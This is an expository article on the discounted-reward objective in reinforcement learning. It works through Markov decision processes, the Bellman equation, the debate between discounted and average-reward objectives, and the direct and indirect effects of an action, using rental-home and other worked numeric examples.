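# The discounted-reward objective in reinforcement learning and the indirect effects of actions through the state

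## States, actions and the discounted sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience how to make a series of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists game playing, robotics, online commerce, healthcare and, more recently, fine-tuning large language models among its uses.

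Many decisions in reinforcement learning affect both the immediate reward and the rewards available later. In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a mobile robot must choose whether to enter another room in search of trash or head back to its charging station. Entering the room may yield more trash, but it also uses charge, which limits what the robot can do next. A good decision rule has to weigh the possible trash against the lost charge. The usual mathematical description of such problems is the Markov decision process, and a common goal is to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes.

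The description predates the learning programs. Sutton and Barto trace it to Richard Bellman, who introduced it in 1957 as part of his work on optimal control, the problem of steering a system well over time. In 1960 Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration, a way to compute the best decisions when the system's behavior is already known. In 1989 Chris Watkins combined the description with learning from experience, in a form that many researchers have since adopted.

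### The Markov decision process

Time runs in steps. At each step an agent, the field's word for whatever makes the decisions, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A Markov decision process (MDP for short) consists of:

- a set of states s;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
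- a reward function r(s, a), the immediate reward to expect from taking action a in state s.

Chen and colleagues list the discount factor as a fifth part. Sutton and Barto assign to the environment everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors therefore belong to the environment, and so does the calculation of the reward, even when it takes place inside the robot.

*Markovian Interference in Experiments* by Farias, Li and colleagues (2022), a paper on experiments in systems such as online marketplaces, gives a small example with a single rental home. The home is either free or occupied. When it is free, a customer arrives with probability 0.5 at each step. The owner's two actions are to show a special offer or not to show it. A customer who arrives books with probability 0.7 if shown the offer and 0.5 otherwise. An occupied home becomes free with probability 0.5 at each step,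 whatever the owner does. Each booking earns 1, and nothing else, including the offer, earns or costs anything.

Farias and colleagues leave the probabilities as symbols and allow for any number of homes; one home and round numbers keep the arithmetic short. Multiplying the chance of an arrival by the chance of a booking gives the whole process:

| State now | Action | Next state free | Next state occupied | Expected reward |
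|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No offer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Free | Offer | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Occupied | Either | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The states must have the Markov property, which means that once we know the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to the probabilities of the next state and reward. The rental home has this property because a guest who arrived five steps ago is exactly as likely to leave now as one who arrived at the last step. If every stay instead lasted exactly three steps, "occupied" would not be enough of a description, because the chance of finding the home free at the next step would depend on when the guest arrived. The remedy is to add the missing information to the state, in this case the number of steps left in the stay.

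For this reason Sutton and Barto regard the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the decision problem. The state can always be defined as the entire history so far, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*. The property then holds automatically, though the state may be far too large to work with. If the right state exists but the agent sees only part of it, or its observations are noisy, the problem is called a partially observable MDP and is much harder to solve.

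The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. It may be deterministic, with all the probability on one action in each state, or random. An owner who tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to make the offer follows a random policy with π(offer | free) = 0.5. Under that policy, a free home gets a booking in any one step with probability 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.30.

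### The return and the effective horizon

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. In a task with a natural end, such as a game, the plain sum will do. A task that goes on indefinitely needs something else, because the plain sum can be infinite under a good policy and a mediocre one alike. The discounted return gets round this by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If Rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, the return from step t on is

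Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + γ³Rₜ₊₃ + …

(Sutton and Barto write Rₜ₊₁ for the reward that follows the action at step t. Both conventions are common and differ only in labeling.) The sum is finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

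The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and is then called the effective horizon. Chen and colleagues relate it to a half-life, the number of steps h after which a reward counts half as much as the same reward now. The half-life satisfies γʰ = ½, and for γ close to 1 it is about 0.69 times the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 50 steps away |
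|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.605 |

A small change in γ can change the problem a great deal. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the weight of a reward 50 steps away by more than a hundred.

Rewards beyond the horizon still count towards the total. With γ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight falls after the first ten rewards, and with γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent falls after the first hundred. Timing also matters slightly well inside the horizon. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, calculates that with γ = 0.99 a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

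The horizon is also counted in steps, so a discount factor is hard to interpret without knowing how long each step lasts. In another of Murphy's examples, each step lasts a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. For the rental home, γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of about ten days if a step is a day and about ten weeks if a step is a week.

### State values, action values and the advantage

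The return differs from one run to the next because customers come and go by chance. The agent can therefore try to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. The theory mainly uses two versions of this average.

The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy, so writers often add a π to the symbols. Since the policy chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the state value is the average of the action values weighted by these probabilities.

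Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Because V is the average of Q under the policy's action probabilities, the advantages in any state average to zero under the same probabilities. If an action the policy sometimes takes has a positive advantage, another action it sometimes takes must have a negative one. An action the policy never takes has no weight in the average, so its advantage can be positive without any other action having a negative one.

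*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, includes an exercise in which an agent goes left or right from a starting state and returns there two steps later. Going left earns 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, while going right earns 0 and then 2. Suppose the policy picks each action with equal probability and γ is 0.9. The expected return after the agent is back at the start is the same for both actions, so only the first two rewards can make them differ. The discounted sum of those rewards is 1 for left and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for right. Subtracting their average, 1.4, gives an advantage of −0.4 for left and +0.4 for right, even though left has the higher immediate reward. The two actions tie at γ = 0.5, and left is better below that.

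In these terms, the aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy whose state values are as high as possible. For discounted MDPs with finitely many states and actions, some policy always reaches the maximum in every state at once, even though a policy that does well from one state might do badly from another. Chen and colleagues add that this optimal policy need not involve any randomness.

### The Bellman equation

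To compute V straight from its definition, one would have to average over endless streams of rewards. Bellman's equation avoids this by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. The derivation begins by splitting the return into its first reward and the rest:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γ(Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …) = Rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Now take expected values on both sides, for a process that starts in state s and follows π. The first term becomes the expected immediate reward. As for the second, after one step the process is in some state s′, and by the Markov property the expected return from that point depends on s′ and on nothing that came before. It is therefore just V(s′). Averaging over the actions that the policy may take, and over the states that may follow each of them, gives the Bellman equation:

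V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the action value Q(s, a). It has one term for the immediate reward and another for the value of the next state, and an action affects the return through these two quantities.

Sutton and Barto give an example that shows both terms clearly. An agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9, and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from one special square, A, earns 10 and sends the agent to a square on the bottom row, where bumps are frequent and the value is −1.3. The value of A is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than the reward for leaving it. Any move from a second special square, B, earns only 5 but sends the agent to a square with a value of a little under 0.4, so the value of B is 5.3, which is more than the reward for leaving it.

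For the rental home there are two states and so two equations. Under the coin-toss policy, with γ = 0.9, they are

V(free) = 0.30 × [1 + 0.9 V(occupied)] + 0.70 × 0.9 V(free)

V(occupied) = 0.50 × 0.9 V(free) + 0.50 × 0.9 V(occupied)

Collecting terms in the second equation gives 0.55 V(occupied) = 0.45 V(free), so the value of an occupied home is 9/11 of the value of a free one. The first equation simplifies to 0.37 V(free) = 0.30 + 0.27 V(occupied). Putting 9/11 of V(free) in place of V(occupied) leaves 0.1491 V(free) = 0.30, and hence

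V(free) ≈ 2.012 and V(occupied) ≈ 1.646.

An owner who starts with a free home can expect future bookings worth about 2.0 after discounting. If the home starts occupied, that value is 0.366 lower, because the owner can't take a booking until the guest leaves. A booking therefore earns a reward of 1 but also moves the home into the less valuable of its two states.

The same method works for any finite MDP. There is one linear equation for each state, and the system has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Chen and colleagues prove this by showing that if two different sets of guesses are put into the right-hand side of the equations, the largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. Putting a solution into the right-hand side gives back the same solution, so the gap between two different solutions would not shrink, which contradicts this bound.

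The property also gives us a way to compute the values. We can put any guess into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. For the rental home, starting from zero in both states, ten rounds give 1.358 and 0.993, and fifty give 2.003 and 1.637. Because the guesses start at zero, ten rounds count exactly the rewards of the first ten steps, so the shortfall after ten rounds is the value beyond the effective horizon. These calculations require knowing the transition probabilities and the rewards. An agent that doesn't know them has to estimate values from experience.

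### Bandit problems, where actions leave the state unchanged

The bandit problem is a simpler case, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The agent chooses among several arms, each of which gives random rewards with its own unknown average. At every step it pulls one arm and collects the reward, and no pull affects the rewards that the arms will give later.

In a contextual bandit, the state varies from step to step and the agent sees it before choosing an action, but the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next. Murphy mentions online advertising, where the state describes the web page the user is viewing, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click. He also mentions clinical trials, where the state describes the current patient and the action is the treatment. Modelling either as a contextual bandit means assuming that today's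 advertisement or treatment does not affect which page or patient comes next.

Gazi and colleagues show the difference between an MDP and a contextual bandit with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Only the MDP diagram has an arrow from the action to the next state.

If the agent's action does not affect the next state, the term γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) in the Bellman equation is the same for every action. The action with the highest immediate reward then also has the highest action value, for any γ. As Sutton and Barto observe, an agent that considers only immediate reward would choose just as well as a farsighted one. Learning can still be difficult, because the agent has to try actions it knows little about to find out which is best, but it does not need to plan once it knows their average rewards.

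Renting out the home would be a bandit problem if the owner had enough identical homes that one was always free. Under the coin-toss policy, each step would then bring a booking with probability 0.30, and the state value would be 0.30/(1 − 0.9) = 3. With a single home that starts free, the value is 2.012, about a third lower, because the owner loses bookings at steps when an earlier guest is still in the home.

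## What the discount factor means and whether it belongs in the objective

The values of the rental home's two states, 2.012 and 1.646, hold for γ = 0.9, a number that doesn't come from the description of customers and bookings. The discount factor sometimes describes a real feature of the problem, such as an interest rate, but often a designer picks it because the theory needs a number below 1. That choice can then determine which policy comes out as best.

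### What γ can stand for

One such feature is a preference for earlier reward. If the owner can earn interest at rate i per step, a payment of 1 at the next step is worth 1/(1 + i) now. Setting γ = 1/(1 + i) gives i = (1 − γ)/γ, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to interest of about 11 per cent per step. That rate would be absurd for a step of one day, but some businesses face such rates over a year. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) also mentions inflation and impatience as reasons to prefer earlier reward.

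The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the process goes on. Suppose the owner's lease ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the owner does. The owner certainly collects the current reward R₀. R₁ arrives only if the lease survives one step, which has probability γ, and Rₜ only if it survives t steps, which has probability γᵗ. Because the ending does not depend on states or actions, the expected total, with no discounting at all, is

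E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

This equals the expected discounted return. The survival probabilities sum to the average lifetime of the process, which therefore equals the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, the lease lasts ten steps on average, and the owner can expect 2.012 bookings from a free home before the lease ends.

The equivalence no longer holds if the agent can influence when the process ends. If a robot is more likely to break down when it drives fast, its survival probability depends on its action, which a constant γ can't represent. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) instead makes the discount a function of the transition, γ(s, a, s′). Each reward is then multiplied by the discounts of all the transitions before it. A discount of 0 on the last move of a game removes all later rewards from that game's return, so the next game can begin in the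 same process.

White tries this on a simulated taxi that loses 1 on most steps and a little more for each turn. The penalty for turning doubles once a passenger is aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi learns to reach the passenger with few turns but ends up facing the wrong way for the rest of the trip, and scores −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approaches from a better direction and scores −7.7. White also tries setting the discount to 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with a passenger, instead of only when it picks one up. The taxi then keeps driving back to that point, where its future losses stop counting, and never delivers anyone.

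In many problems there is neither an interest rate nor a real chance of ending. A unit of electricity wasted in a data centre next week costs as much as one wasted now, and the cooling system will still be running. In such problems, γ keeps an infinite sum finite. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting and count it as part of the solution method. Discounting also makes the repeated-guessing method for the Bellman equation converge, and practitioners often lower γ further to make learning easier.

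### What the axioms of rational choice imply

A constant γ would be easier to defend if it followed from general principles of rational choice. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) traces the first such derivation to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1960. Its central assumption, stationarity, is that if two streams of outcomes begin with the same outcome, removing it from both and moving the rest one step earlier does not change which stream is better. Suppose also that the value of a stream is a sum with a separate term for each date. Then moving a stream by one step must rescale all its terms by the same factor, γ. Assuming impatience makes γ less than 1.

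Most derivations in this tradition assume that outcomes are certain, whereas an agent in an MDP faces chance at every step. Pitis starts instead from preferences over pairs of a state and a policy to follow from it, and over gambles between such pairs. Four of his seven axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory. The other three are:

- Two policies that lead to identical behaviour from a state are equally good there.
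- The agent ranks its future plans in the same way just before an action and just after it.
- What happens after the first n steps matters less and less as n grows.

From these axioms Pitis derives an equation that looks like Bellman's:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of the next state)

Here the agent follows some fixed policy after action a. The discount Γ comes from the axiom about plans. Two utility scales that rank every gamble the same way can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The utility scales before and after the action must therefore be related in this way, with R as the constant and Γ as the multiplier. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action. It can exceed 1 for some of them, as long as the weight on the distant future shrinks toward zero.

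Pitis gives an example whose utilities no constant γ can reproduce. A walker follows a cliff forever along a low path (worth 100), a middle path (worth 0) or a high path (worth 50). The walker can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that start higher up and end on the low path. With γ = 0.9, the utilities of the routes that end on the low path determine the reward of every move. Under those rewards, staying high is worth −30 and staying in the middle is worth −20, which reverses the order of the two paths. The same reversal occurs for every γ below 1.

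Pitis shows that for any fixed γ below 1, there is exactly one reward function under which the optimal policy and its values match the true utilities. The ranking of worse policies may still be wrong, as in the cliff example. This matters mainly for an agent that can't find the optimal policy.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar result from preferences over histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. They add one axiom to the standard four. Under the new axiom, putting the same transition t in front of any two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on t but not on the histories. Strength of preference has a meaning here because the agent also ranks gambles between histories. The five axioms hold exactly when the agent's preferences match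 an expected sum of rewards with these transition-dependent discounts. The axioms do not require the discount to be the same for every transition.

The axioms are open to dispute. Bowling and colleagues show that the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a fixed level can violate two of the standard axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward cannot represent goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. Research on more flexible discounts continues. *AdaGamma* (2026) deals with state-dependent discounts, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) deals with general discounting for risk-sensitive agents.

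People do not seem to discount at a constant rate either. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which found little empirical support for the standard model as a description of human behaviour. A well-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + κt) for some positive κ. Suppose κ = 1 and an agent must choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that comes four steps later. If the smaller reward is ten steps away, the weighted rewards are 1/11 = 0.091 and 2/15 = 0.133, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. If the smaller reward is immediate, they are 1 and 2/5 = 0.4, so the agent takes the smaller one. The choice reverses when the smaller reward is three steps away.

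With a constant γ this cannot happen. The agent compares γᵈ with 2γᵈ⁺⁴, where d is the delay until the smaller reward, and γᵈ cancels, so the choice does not depend on d. Under hyperbolic discounting, infinite sums of rewards can also be infinite, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

### How γ selects the policy

When γ is constant, its size determines how long a delay the agent will accept. A reward of 2 that comes k steps after a reward of 1 is worth waiting for only if 2γᵏ > 1, or equivalently γ > 2^(−1/k).

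*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses a choice of this kind. From a starting state, going left earns 1 immediately, and going right earns 2 "after five time steps". The threshold for γ is 0.841 if the 2 is the fifth reward after the choice, four steps later than the 1, and 0.871 if it comes five steps later than the 1. The calculations below use four steps and assume that both routes take five steps to return to the start. Going left then earns 0.2 per step in the long run and going right earns 0.4, but an agent with γ = 0.8 always goes left.

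The thresholds change if one route is longer than the other, because the agent can repeat the shorter one more often. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, describes an agent that chooses between a printer round of five steps and a mail round of ten. The printer round earns 5 at its end. The paper gives the reward for the mail round as 10, but its stated average of 2 per step requires 20. With 20, the two values at the moment of choice are

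5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵) for the printer and 20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰) for the mail.

Since 1 − γ¹⁰ = (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), the mail round is better when 4γ⁵ > 1 + γ⁵, which simplifies to γ⁵ > 1/3, or γ > 0.803. Schneckenreither gives the same threshold. Comparing a single round of each would give a threshold of 0.758, but it would leave out the second printer round that fits into the same ten steps.

An agent whose γ is below the threshold is right to take the quicker reward if γ is a real survival probability, but if γ is artificial, that choice needlessly halves what the agent could earn.

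### The argument that discounted control is not an optimisation problem

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting does not belong in the objective of a continuing task, one that goes on without dividing naturally into episodes. Their examples of such tasks include routing internet packets and managing a warehouse's stock.

An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a single number. Under the usual definition for discounted reward, a policy is optimal if its value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state. This definition doesn't give each policy a single number. It only partially orders policies, because if each of two policies is better in some states, neither ranks above the other.

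The partial order causes no trouble when the agent can represent every policy, for instance with a table that lists an action for each state, because at least one policy is then best in every state (see the previous section). But large problems have too many states for a table, so agents use function approximation, such as a neural network with a limited number of weights, which can represent only some policies. These usually don't include a policy that is best in every state, and there may be no best policy among them.

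A small example shows how this can happen. A stall sells either ice cream or soup each day. Ice cream earns 1 on a warm day, soup earns 1 on a cold day, and the wrong choice earns nothing. After a warm day the next is warm with probability 0.9, and after a cold day the next is cold with probability 0.8. An owner who could adapt to the weather would earn 1 every day. Suppose the owner's policy has to be the same in all weathers. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equations give:

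| Policy | Value on a warm day | Value on a cold day | Average reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ice cream | 7.568 | 4.865 | 0.667 |
| Always soup | 2.432 | 5.135 | 0.333 |

Always choosing ice cream has a higher value than always choosing soup if the first day is warm, but a lower value if it is cold. Choosing at random each day gives values in between, so none of the available policies is best in both states.

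To rank such policies, we need to choose a weight for each state and compare the weighted averages of the values. One option is to weight states by how likely the process is to start in them. If the stall's first day is cold, soup ranks higher, even though two-thirds of all days are warm and ice cream earns twice as much in the long run. Naik and colleagues object that this gives undue importance to the start of a process that never ends. The agent might never return to its starting states.

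A designer could also choose the weights by hand. The agent would then need the weights as extra information, and Naik and colleagues regard this as an extension of the usual problem that is useful in some applications. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends in it, which leads to an objective in which γ no longer matters.

To see why, let d(s) be the long-run share of time that the policy spends in state s. The average reward, r̄, is the expected immediate reward in each state weighted by d(s). Now multiply the Bellman equation for each state by d(s) and add up the results:

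Σₛ d(s)V(s) = r̄ + γ Σₛ′ [Σₛ d(s)P(s′ | s)] V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ under the policy. The expression in square brackets is the share of time spent in s′ one step later. In the long run the shares no longer change, so this is just d(s′). The weighted average of the values, which we can call W, therefore appears on both sides, and the equation becomes W = r̄ + γW. Its solution is

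W = r̄/(1 − γ).

This holds for the rental home. Under the coin-toss policy a free home becomes occupied with probability 0.30 and an occupied one becomes free with probability 0.50, so the home is free 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 of the time. The average reward is 0.625 × 0.30 = 0.1875 bookings per step. Weighting each state's value by the fraction of time spent in that state gives 0.625 × 2.012 + 0.375 × 1.646 = 1.875, which is 0.1875/0.1. With γ = 0.5 the values fall to 0.5 and 0.167, and the weighted average is 0.375, or 0.1875/0.5.

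For any γ, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by W gives the same order as ranking them by average reward. Naik and colleagues conclude that the average reward should be the objective in continuing tasks.

### Why greedy choices can miss the best average

An algorithm that uses discounted values does not necessarily maximise the average reward, as the agent that goes left at γ = 0.8 shows. Common algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa estimate action values from experience and mostly choose greedily, taking the action with the highest estimated Q in each state. W, however, is an average over all the states that a policy visits.

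The difference is visible in the values along the two routes with γ = 0.8, for a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right:

| Steps since the choice | Value when always going left | Value when always going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.487 | 1.219 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 1.523 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1.904 |
| 3 | 0.952 | 2.380 |
| 4 | 1.190 | 2.975 |
| Average over the route | 1.000 | 2.000 |

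Going right has the higher value at every point except the start, the only place where the agent has a choice. The averages are 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1 and 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2, as the formula requires. A greedy agent compares the values at the start and goes left, ignoring the time it would spend in the better states of the right-hand route.

An algorithm could use discounted values and still have W as its objective, for example by adjusting a network's weights to increase W directly. As Naik and colleagues point out, γ would then be a tuning parameter that affects how well the algorithm learns but not its objective. In a greedy algorithm, changing γ changes the problem being solved.

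### Replies to the argument

The claim in the title of Naik and colleagues' paper is true if optimality is defined state by state. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, instead define the discounted objective as the expected return from a start state drawn from a given distribution. This objective assigns each policy a single number, so it ranks all policies, including those that a limited network can represent. Discounted control is then an ordinary optimisation problem. Naik and colleagues also consider this objective, but they dispute whether it suits a continuing task.

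That depends on what γ stands for. Suppose the stall opens on a cold day and the city closes it for good with probability 0.1 at the end of each day. Soup brings in 5.135 on average before the closure and ice cream 4.865, so an owner who has to commit to one of them should sell soup. The early days deserve more weight because the stall may have closed before the later ones. If the stall will stay open for years and γ = 0.9 is used only to keep the sum finite, the same choice earns only half of the possible income.

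The argument also does not apply to episodic tasks. In a game that ends, the plain sum of rewards already gives each policy one number. Naik and colleagues accept this, but add that some episodic tasks are better treated as continuing because their episodes are so long. The average reward would be a poor objective for a game that ends. Dewanto and Gallagher note that if we model the end of an episode as a final state in which the agent stays forever and earns nothing, every policy has an average reward of exactly 0.

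The average has a related weakness in continuing tasks, because it ignores the rewards in any finite stretch of time. Schneckenreither gives an example in which one policy earns 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both average 1 per step, but the first policy's total reward so far is always either equal to the second's or 2 higher. An agent that maximised only the average would be indifferent between them.

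### Blackwell optimality and the critical discount factor

In 1962 David Blackwell described a standard that avoids this indifference. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some discount factor below 1, it is optimal in every state for all γ from that value up to 1. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

The reason a large γ favours a high average is that, in the common case where the average reward does not depend on the starting state, the discounted value splits into three parts:

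V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e(s)

The bias h(s) is the total extra reward, compared with the long-run average, that the agent can expect from starting in s. The remainder e(s) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. For the rental home with γ = 0.9, the first part is 1.875 in both states. The bias is +0.141 for a free home and −0.234 for an occupied one, so the two parts add up to 2.016 and 1.641, within 0.006 of the exact values. As γ approaches 1, the first part grows without limit, so a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher discounted value in every state. Two policies with the same average can still differ in bias, and the one that earns 2, 0, 2, 0, … has a bias higher by 1.

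According to the theory, the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and some policy is optimal throughout each one. Naik and colleagues' two-choice example has two intervals, separated at 0.841. At the stall, always selling ice cream becomes the better of the two policies on both kinds of day once γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909, which is slightly above the 0.9 used in the table.

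We can calculate these thresholds because we know all the probabilities and rewards, but a learning agent doesn't know them. The threshold also depends on how long actions take to have consequences. If the reward of 2 came 50 steps after the reward of 1, γ would have to exceed 0.986, and with a delay of 500 steps it would have to exceed 0.9986. For any γ below 1, the agent will prefer the smaller reward if the delay is long enough. An agent that has never waited long enough to receive the larger reward also has no evidence that its γ is too low.

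Setting γ very close to 1 also causes problems, because the part of the value that is common to all states becomes very large. In the rental home example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this part from 1.875 to 18.75, while the difference in value between a free and an occupied home increases only from 0.366 to 0.374. In one of Schneckenreither's examples with γ = 0.99, the values of a better and a worse action are 100.502 and 100.482, so an error of 0.1% in one estimate can reverse their order. Larger discount factors also tend to slow learning and make its estimates noisier.

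### Learning from the average reward

Average-reward methods estimate r̄ and subtract it from every reward. The values they learn are then the biases, which satisfy

h(s) = r(s) − r̄ + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) h(s′),

where r(s) is the expected immediate reward in state s under the policy. The equation determines only the differences between states, and those are enough for choosing actions. For the rental home, subtracting the equation for an occupied home from the one for a free home gives a difference of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, which is the limit of the gaps of 0.366 and 0.374 found above. There is no γ to choose and no large common part.

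Reward centering subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward but keeps the discount factor. In a continuing task, subtracting a constant c from every reward lowers every value by c/(1 − γ), which makes the differences between actions stand out more. Subtracting a fixed constant does not change the ranking of policies at a given γ. Centering therefore makes it easier to learn with a γ close to 1, but it does not correct a γ that is too low. In the two-choice example with γ = 0.8, an agent with centered rewards still goes left.

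Schneckenreither's algorithm combines the subtraction with two discount factors. It compares actions by their values at the larger factor, which can be 1, and treats very small differences as ties. It then breaks ties with the smaller factor, which favours the action that brings the reward sooner. In the example with the alternating rewards, once the agent has settled on the better policy, the two actions have values of 0.493 and 0.492 at γ = 0.999, and 0.555 and 0.145 at γ = 0.8. Schneckenreither reports that the algorithm found the optimal policy on all three of his test problems, one of which was deciding when to admit new customers to a queue. These problems were deliberately small, so they do not show how well the method would work with a large neural network.

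Zhang and Ross do use neural networks. They adapt TRPO, an algorithm that improves a policy in steps of limited size, to the average reward, and compare this version with the discounted one on simulated robots that have to run as fast as possible. During training, a robot that falls receives a penalty of 100 and continues from a random state. In testing, a fall ends the run, and the score is the undiscounted sum of rewards. On the simplest robot, HalfCheetah, TRPO with its best discount factor does as well as the average-reward version. On the hardest, Humanoid, the average-reward version scores 50.1 per cent higher in runs of up to 1,000 steps and 913 per cent higher in runs of up to 10,000.

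Most of that last gap seems to arise because the average-reward Humanoid stays upright. It never fell in ten long runs, each with a different random seed, while the discounted Humanoid lasted 883 steps on average and never more than 4,806. In the run that Zhang and Ross plot, the discounted Humanoid started faster but moved more erratically, as one might expect when training gives the next few steps the most weight. It performed best with γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of only 20 steps, and raising γ further did not necessarily help. The comparison covers three simulated robots and one family of algorithms, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

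The average-reward approach also needs more assumptions. The average is a single number only if the process eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts, a condition the discounted theory doesn't need. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that repeating the Bellman calculation without a discount is not guaranteed to converge. The time scale of the problem still affects learning. Zhang and Ross prove a limit on how much the average reward can fall when the policy changes. This limit is looser when the process takes longer to get from one state to another, so the algorithm has to change its policy in smaller steps.

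## The direct and the indirect effect of an action

As the Bellman equation showed, an action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

To measure how much difference action a makes, we need an alternative to compare it with. If the alternative is action b in the same state, then

direct effect = r(s, a) − r(s, b)

indirect effect = γ × (E[V(s′)] after a − E[V(s′)] after b)

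and the two add up to Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

In the rental-home example, suppose that γ = 0.9 and the owner keeps tossing a coin at later steps. If the home is free now, showing the special offer raises the chance of a booking from 0.25 to 0.35, so its direct effect is +0.100. It also makes the home 0.10 more likely to be occupied at the next step, and an occupied home is worth 0.366 less than a free one. The indirect effect is therefore −0.9 × 0.10 × 0.366 = −0.033, and the total is +0.067. The offer is still worth showing, but its total effect is a third smaller than its direct effect because a booking makes the home unavailable to other guests.

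Most of this indirect effect comes at the next step, where an occupied home misses a 0.30 chance of a booking. This accounts for −0.9 × 0.10 × 0.30 = −0.027. After that step, a home that was free and one that was occupied differ by only 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 in their chance of being free, so each further step adds 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 times as much as the one before. The same small disturbance would reduce the discounted reward more in a system that recovers more slowly.

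### From one action to a whole policy

An owner usually wants to know what happens if the offer becomes standard. From a free home, never showing the offer is worth 1.774 and always showing it is worth 2.225, a difference of 0.451. The performance difference lemma builds such a difference up from single actions. Researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's work of 1960. For any two policies and any starting state s₀,

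V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E[A_old(s₀, a₀) + γA_old(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_old(s₂, a₂) + …]

The advantages on the right belong to the old policy, but the states and actions are the ones that occur under the new policy.

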